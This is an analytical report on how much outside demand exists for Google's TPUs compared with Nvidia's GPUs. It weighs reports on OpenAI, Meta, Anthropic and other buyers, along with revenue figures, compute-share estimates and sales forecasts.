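On 27 October 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI planned to buy Google's AI chips, citing a person familiar with the matter but giving no financial terms (*OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google's Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) reported the same plan, also from an anonymous source, and said both companies had declined to comment. Some newsletters then wrote incorrectly that OpenAI had announced the plan.

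LeMagIT's *L'idée discutable d'OpenAI d'acheter des puces à Google Cloud* (2026) reported on 2 November that OpenAI had half-confirmed it would put TPUs in the data centres that run its models. Neither OpenAI nor Google seems to have announced an order since.

Parekh takes OpenAI's advertisement for an engineer to optimise its models for TPUs as a sign that it has moved beyond testing. 龙 points out that the engineer will have broad control over the technical work, which suggests that the work is still at an early stage. The second reading seems more likely, since a company about to run large models on TPUs would probably already have someone in charge.

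Bloomberg describes the plan as part of an effort to add computing power quickly, and LeMagIT says OpenAI wants more capacity to sell. If capacity is the main motive, OpenAI could be buying TPUs because it cannot get enough GPUs, whichever chip it prefers.

OpenAI is also spreading its risks. It uses or has ordered chips from AMD, Amazon and Cerebras, and in June 2026 it unveiled its own chip, which it designed with Broadcom and plans to start using by the end of the year. Richard Ho, a former Google engineer who worked on TPUs, runs OpenAI's chip team. TPUs would be one more source among many, which fits the interpretation that OpenAI wants them as insurance.

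OpenAI could still want TPUs partly to bargain with Nvidia. A 1% price cut on $600 billion of Nvidia servers would save it $6 billion, enough to buy 240,000 Ironwoods at the $25,000 per chip that Anthropic reportedly paid. A real order is also a more convincing threat than a trial, because Nvidia can see that OpenAI has software that works on TPUs. OpenAI could therefore gain from buying a fairly large number of TPUs even if it thought GPUs were slightly better value.

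An anonymous report puts pressure on Nvidia without requiring anything of OpenAI, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI prefers TPUs. A signed multi-year contract or a decision to train a leading model on TPUs would be much stronger evidence.

### Meta's return to TPUs

Meta now uses TPUs to serve AI models in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*, which cites a Google announcement from October 2026. The models run on the TorchTPU version of SGLang.

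Neither the number of chips nor the price is public. Meta may be one of the unnamed customers that received Google's first deliveries of TPU systems earlier in the year.

Financing from Google probably does not explain Meta's purchase. Google is not known to own a stake in Meta or to have lent it money, and Meta earns enough from advertising to pay for the chips itself. The two also compete in advertising, so Meta has some reason to avoid making Google richer.

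A preference for TPUs is more plausible in Meta's case than it would be for a new customer. Meta knew the weaknesses of TPUs from the contracts it cancelled in 2023, and its PyTorch team spent more than a year working on TorchTPU with Google. That would be a lot of work just to put pressure on Nvidia, although better PyTorch support also helps Meta bargain with all its chip suppliers.

Still, Meta has not replaced its GPUs. It designed Muse Spark Open around them, and Ironwood was not clearly cheaper than Nvidia's chips for that model. Meta's purchase is good evidence that TPUs are now good enough for some of its inference. Meta has not disclosed how its new orders divide between Google and Nvidia, so it is not clear whether the company prefers TPUs.

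## What other customers choose

Apart from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, most companies that buy or rent AI chips still use Nvidia's. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, and Google's sales of TPU systems were probably less than a tenth of that. Google counts about 100 outside TPU customers, from AI labs to universities, but most of the money probably comes from Anthropic.

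### What Nvidia and Google sell

NVIDIA reported $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier and 21% from the previous quarter. It was the company's first quarterly report since its founder, Jensen Huang, stepped down as chief executive, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

Nvidia divides its data-centre customers into two groups, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, accounted for $60.1 billion of revenue. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises accounted for $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The growth rates imply that sales to hyperscalers rose by about 70%, so the second group's share of data-centre revenue grew from about 31% to 44%.

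Nvidia is therefore doing very well with buyers too small to design their own chips. But some of these buyers are AI clouds, which rent many of their chips to large companies, so the sales don't show who uses the chips. CoreWeave, for example, rents computing capacity to Anthropic.

Alphabet does not report TPU revenue separately, but its cloud results set a rough upper limit on sales of TPU systems. Google Cloud's revenue was $24.8 billion in the second quarter, when Google delivered its first TPU systems, and $30.7 billion in the third. Even if TPU systems accounted for the whole $5.9 billion increase, that would be only about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The real figure is probably lower. Haranas quotes Kurian as saying that cloud growth was very strong even without TPU system sales.

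That limit does not cover TPUs that Google rents out. Alphabet combines this rent with what customers pay for GPUs, storage and other cloud services.

Google Cloud's backlog of signed business grew from $514 billion in July to $561 billion at the end of September. Alphabet expects to turn just over 55% of it into revenue within 24 months, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the earnings call. That would average more than $154 billion a year, compared with $123 billion at the third-quarter rate. The backlog covers everything Google Cloud sells, not just TPUs.

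Kurian also said on the call that all of Google's TPU inventory is for contracts customers have already signed. Google has to buy the components and build the systems before it can bill anyone, so its reported sales lag behind its orders. TPU sales should rise in 2027 even if no new customers sign up.

### Share of revenue and share of computing power

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (January 2026), a summary of estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google owns about 25% of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that TPUs provide about three quarters of that. TPUs owned by Google therefore make up about 19% of the world total.

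Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total at the equivalent of more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, so Google's TPUs were equivalent to nearly 3 million.

The TPU's share of revenue is much smaller than its share of computing power, for three main reasons:

- Google uses most of its TPUs itself, and those chips bring in no revenue from chip sales.
- Nvidia charges more for the same computing power. A GB200 costs about $69,000 with its share of the rack, while Anthropic reportedly paid about $25,000 for each Ironwood, which has a peak FP8 speed only 8% lower. If each company sold a million of these chips, each would supply about half of the computing power, but Nvidia would get 73% of the revenue.
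- A sale counts as revenue all at once, while rent comes in over several years. An Ironwood that Google sells for $25,000 adds that amount to a single quarter. If Google rents it out at $1.60 an hour instead, it adds only about $3,500 per quarter.

The shares of computing power have weaknesses too. Epoch AI converts each chip into H100 equivalents based on its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. By this measure, a B300 is worth about as much as an Ironwood, although the B300 is nearly three times as fast for a customer who can use 4-bit arithmetic (FP4). The conversion also ignores differences in memory and software. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, which depends mainly on arithmetic speed.

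### Taking out Google's own use

Total TPU capacity is a poor measure of what outside customers prefer. If Nvidia supplies 60% of the world's computing power and TPUs supply 19%, TPUs provide 24% of the two companies' combined total. But much of the TPU capacity runs Gemini, Search and other Google products, and Google has not disclosed how much outside customers use.

The table shows what the TPU's share would be under different assumptions. It leaves out the TPUs that Google uses itself, and it counts all of Nvidia's GPUs as going to outside customers.

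| Part of Google's TPUs that outside customers use | TPU share of the outside market, compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 25% | 7% |
| 50% | 14% |

Even if outsiders used half of all TPUs, the share would fall from 24% to 14%. These estimates are for around the end of 2025, before Google began selling TPU systems for other companies' data centres, so the share is probably higher now.

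Nvidia's sales are also concentrated among a few customers. Epoch AI notes that the company's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and early 2026. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All except Google relied mainly on Nvidia.

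Amazon and Microsoft compete with Google Cloud and design their own AI chips. They would have good reasons not to buy TPUs even if TPUs were clearly better than GPUs, so their purchases from Nvidia are weak evidence about the quality of either chip. Meta and Oracle, the other two hyperscalers besides Google, have no large chip business of their own, and both have decided to use TPUs for part of their capacity since Google began offering them more widely.

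### How much of the demand comes from Anthropic?

Google's executives have given slightly different numbers of TPU customers. Kurian said in late October that Google had more than 100 "significant" TPU customers. Less than two weeks later, Vahdat put the number at nearly 100, according to 刘. The two may have counted differently.

Vahdat's examples were leading AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. Kurian mentioned AI labs, capital markets, financial institutions and other enterprises. 龙, citing The Information, says Apple, the trading firm Citadel Securities and many start-ups have rented TPUs.

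Counting customers is a poor way to estimate how much each one spends. If Google had 99 TPU customers besides Anthropic, and each spent $100 million a year for five years, their total would be $49.5 billion, less than a third of the $161.2 billion that Anthropic has committed to TPU leases through Broadcom. A university would normally spend far less than $100 million a year on chips.

Anthropic also accounts for a large part of Google Cloud's backlog. Its minimum payments to Google Cloud stood at $114.5 billion in October, about a fifth of the $561 billion backlog, although some of that money may be for other chips or services.

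The argument that the growth of TPUs outside Google comes from a single customer is weaker now than it was at the start of 2026. Meta has since begun to serve models on TPUs, and Oracle has agreed to buy TPUs and rent them out from 2027. Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake, has a $16.8 billion contract with Google, according to Alphabet's quarterly filing as reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Shan and colleagues also count OpenAI as a customer, but they cite only its job advertisement.

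Oracle and Crux AI are weaker evidence of broad demand than Meta, because they will supply TPUs to other companies. If those companies are Anthropic and OpenAI, the demand will still come from a few AI labs. The Crux AI contract is also weaker evidence because Google helped set up the company, and because the contract is only about a tenth as large as Anthropic's leases.

Google's financial support makes some of the other demand hard to interpret too. According to Rijo, Alphabet has promised up to $98.5 billion in guarantees and similar support for other companies' data centres and power equipment. Some of this probably helps operators that use TPUs, such as Fluidstack. Such support, like Nvidia's for neoclouds, may lead a company to choose a chip partly for the financing that comes with it.

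Meta is the best counterexample, because it uses the TPUs itself and apparently did not need Google's money to get them. But it is impossible to say how much Meta reduces Google's dependence on Anthropic without knowing how many TPUs it has.

### Choices inside Google Cloud

Google Cloud's customers offer the clearest comparison because they can rent either chip from Google. They don't have to move their data to another cloud or negotiate with a new supplier, so their choice depends more on the chips, the software and the prices.

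Only a few of these choices are public. Anthropic, Apple and Citadel Securities have rented TPUs from Google, while OpenAI has rented Nvidia's GPUs there, according to 龙. OpenAI had also tried TPUs in 2025 but evidently still wanted Nvidia's chips, and its existing software may be enough to explain why.

Alphabet has not disclosed how its cloud customers divide their spending between the two chips, but Epoch AI's estimates offer indirect evidence. About a quarter of Google's computing power, or 6% of the world's, comes from chips other than TPUs. Nearly all of these are presumably Nvidia's GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that GPUs cost Google much more than TPUs. Google would therefore be unlikely to buy so many GPUs unless its cloud customers wanted them.

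If outside customers rented all of those GPUs, they would have to use a third of Google's TPUs to get as much computing power from TPUs as from GPUs. The actual proportions are unclear because Google's own models and services use much of both.

Google is also still adding Nvidia's Rubin systems, which suggests that it expects its customers to keep asking for GPUs.

Even if Alphabet published the split, it would not be a perfect measure of preference, for several reasons:

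- Google DeepMind has first claim on computing capacity, so a customer who wants TPUs may find only GPUs available, or the other way round.
- Google sets both prices. It could make TPUs look popular by renting them cheaply, or keep its scarce TPUs for Gemini by charging more for them.
- Companies that wanted TPUs had to come to Google Cloud, so TPUs are probably more popular among its customers than among cloud customers in general.
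- Most existing contracts date from before October 2026, when Google released TorchTPU. Customers who rejected TPUs because of the software might decide differently now.

Contracts that customers sign in 2027 would be more informative, especially if both chips are available on the same date.

### Different kinds of buyers

The largest AI labs use several kinds of chips at once and have the engineers to do it. Large trading firms may be in a similar position. They employ expert programmers, and many develop their own models, whose dimensions they can choose to suit the TPU. That would explain why Kurian and Vahdat both mention trading firms, although neither says how much these firms spend.

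Mid-sized AI companies are harder to classify as TPU or Nvidia customers. Many start-ups rent TPUs, but a start-up that serves whichever open model its customers want has good reason to stay with Nvidia, whose chips usually run new models from the day they are released. Nvidia's rapid growth among AI clouds is consistent with this, since many such companies rent their chips from these clouds.

Some companies are at least considering a switch to TPUs. Shan and colleagues report that current and potential TPU customers asked Google for results from AgentX, a benchmark that replays coding sessions, because it resembles their work. These requests suggest that the customers care about the cost of running agents and want evidence before they commit, but they don't show how many went on to rent or buy TPUs.

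Most ordinary companies never choose a chip, because they pay for access to a finished model. According to Haranas, Kurian said that more than 2,600 customers had each used at least 100 billion tokens over the past 12 months. That is about 26 times the number of TPU customers. Nearly 90% of the 100 largest American companies use Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for building AI agents, which runs on TPUs.

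These companies chose a model or a software product, and Google chose the chip. Similarly, a company that pays for ChatGPT mostly uses Nvidia's GPUs without having compared them with other chips. Gemini's popularity therefore leads to heavy use of TPUs but provides almost no evidence about whether the companies using Gemini prefer TPUs.

Retailers may be an exception among ordinary companies. Many run large recommendation systems, and Google originally designed parts of the TPU for that kind of work, so a retailer with its own recommendation models could have a technical reason to choose TPUs. However, Vahdat did not say what the retailers on his list use TPUs for.

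Academic researchers mostly use whatever chips they can get, and until 2026 a university could buy Nvidia's chips but not Google's. Counting research papers by the chip used would therefore mainly measure access. The count would also include papers by Google's and Nvidia's own employees, who use their employer's chips.

Surveys of developers have a different bias, because they count people instead of chips. A student who rents one GPU for an afternoon would count as much as an engineer at Anthropic whose code runs on 100,000 TPUs. Such a survey could show that nearly everyone uses Nvidia even if TPUs did a large part of the world's AI computing. It would still help a company judge how easily it can hire people who know each chip.

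### Forecasts of TPU sales

In September 2026, Kurian said that Google's TPU business was more than twice the size of the next largest hyperscaler's chip business, according to Haranas. The obvious rivals are Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia. Kurian was not comparing Google with Nvidia, and he did not explain whether he was counting revenue, chips or computing power.

Analysts expect TPU sales to grow very quickly. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Google's direct sales of TPUs will reach $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028, as 정 reports. These forecasts are uncertain, and Parekh cites another analyst's estimate of $138 billion for 2028, 28% higher. To meet the 2027 forecast, Google would have to sell an average of $21 billion of TPUs each quarter, at least three times what it probably sold in the third quarter of 2026.

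Nvidia's data-centre business would bring in about $430 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate. Google's forecast sales for 2027 would be about a fifth of that, or less if Nvidia keeps growing. Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion in its next quarter, up from $115.8 billion, although that quarter is a week longer than usual.

Even if Morgan Stanley's forecast is right, the sales might come from only a few customers. At $25,000 per chip, $84 billion would buy about 3.4 million Ironwoods. The 3.5 gigawatts of capacity that Anthropic has agreed to get through Broadcom could power about 3.2 million. Anthropic won't receive all of that capacity in one year, newer chips will probably cost more, and the forecast may not include chips that reach Anthropic through Broadcom. But if it does include them, a large part of Google's forecast growth could come from a single customer.
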